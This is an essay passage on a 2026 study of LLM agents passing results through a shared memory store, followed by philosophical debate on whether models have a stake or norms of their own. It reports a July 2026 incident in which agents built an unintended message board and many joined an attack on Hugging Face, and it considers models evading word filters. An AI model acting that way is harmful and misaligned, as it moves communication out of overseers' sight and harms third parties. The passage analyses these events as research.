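*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which four agents had short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for intermediate results. Two of the agents each had half of a calculation and needed the other's result. The instructions never mentioned other agents, and the traces in the store did not show who had written them.

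The researchers built the experiment twice, independently, and ran 50 trials per condition in each version. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra, with the two versions separated by a slash:

| Store | Told to check the workspace again before submitting | Trials where an agent read another's entry | Trials where both agents got the joint answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | Yes | 50 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
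| Shared | No | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Private | Yes | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

All the agents checked the store at the start, when it was still empty. Without the instruction to check again, GPT-6 Astra's agents never listed its contents after their partner had written to it. So a trace usually didn't affect another agent unless the designers included that instruction, which was one ordinary sentence.

The agents readily used results they had not written. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely wrote to the store, and its agents found the joint answer in at most one trial per version. When the researchers put the missing results in the store beforehand, its agents found the answer in 48 and 50 trials. In a GPT-6 Astra trial, two agents with unrelated tasks saved their answers under the same name. One then read 77 where it had written 52, noted that "the cached 77 is incorrect", and submitted 52. It apparently mistook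 the other agent's correct answer for an error in the store.

A pattern could therefore sustain itself in a shared store even if no agent repeated its own behavior. One agent could save a shortcut, a second could use it and save it again, and a third could do the same. Similarly, a footpath can last without anyone walking it twice if enough people use it, and termites coordinate their building through traces that other termites have left in the nest. The experiment didn't test whether a pattern can sustain itself this way, because each agent could take no more than 20 steps and every trial began with a new store. It shows that information can pass between agents, but not that passing it on makes the same behavior more likely.

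Abrahamsson and colleagues also stress that using another agent's trace doesn't show an intention to coordinate. They describe a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI test environments turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. METR, which evaluates AI systems, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. These counts suggest how far behavior can spread through a shared store, but they don't show that the agents as a group had a norm of their own.

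A group of agents could have such a norm even if no single agent did. Di Paolo and colleagues note that a complex institution can follow goals that no member fully knows or controls. To have the norm, the group would need to respond to threats to its shared pattern, for example by restoring the board if someone deleted it, even when the board no longer helped with the agents' tasks.

### Nothing at stake

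Birhane and McGann (2024) argue in *Large Models of What?* that a language model doesn't maintain itself, so nothing it writes can put its existence at risk, and the only values in a conversation are those of the users and of the people and companies behind the model. They compare the model to clay, which limits what a sculptor can do but isn't a collaborator.

Birhane and McGann's main example of what models lack is algospeak. On platforms that filter certain words, people write "unalive" for "dead" so they can keep talking about subjects that matter to them. Birhane and McGann expect that if models felt such pressure, we would already see them steering conversations toward what they "want" to talk about.

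Later behavior looks a little like this. Claude Opus 4 sometimes turned to spiritual bliss even during a safety test, and the agents in July 2026 found a way to communicate that nobody had intended to give them. But training may explain the bliss, and the message board may have been only a means to finish tasks that people had set. A test closer to algospeak would filter out the words that two copies of a model use most often in a blissful conversation. Finding substitutes would show persistence, but it would be better evidence of a stake if the copies tried harder to find them as the filter came closer to ending the subject altogether.

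Functionalists don't require an agent to have a stake. They define a mental state by what it does, such as linking information to action, whatever the system is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that a language model can count as an agent on this view. If it reads that rain is coming, it can infer that someone should take an umbrella and, although it has no hands, tell a person to take one. The philosopher Luciano Floridi requires only that an agent can act without outside control. He describes systems like GPT as "agency without intelligence", and Abrahamsson and colleagues apply this phrase to their own agents.

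Barandiaran and Almendros find this too permissive. If the wind pushes someone toward a bicycle, that is an event, while reaching for the bicycle is an action because the person has a purpose. A functionalist could accept this distinction and answer that an agent looking for a book has a purpose too. The fridge rule would then be a habit because it functions as one, and a bad habit because it delays the search. It wouldn't matter that someone else assigned the task, since employees also get many of their goals from others.

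But an employee can adopt an employer's goal or refuse it, depending on what else matters in their life. Barandiaran and Almendros say a system with norms of its own could likewise accept commands or revolt. They suggest the lack of such norms in current models may be an intended safety feature.
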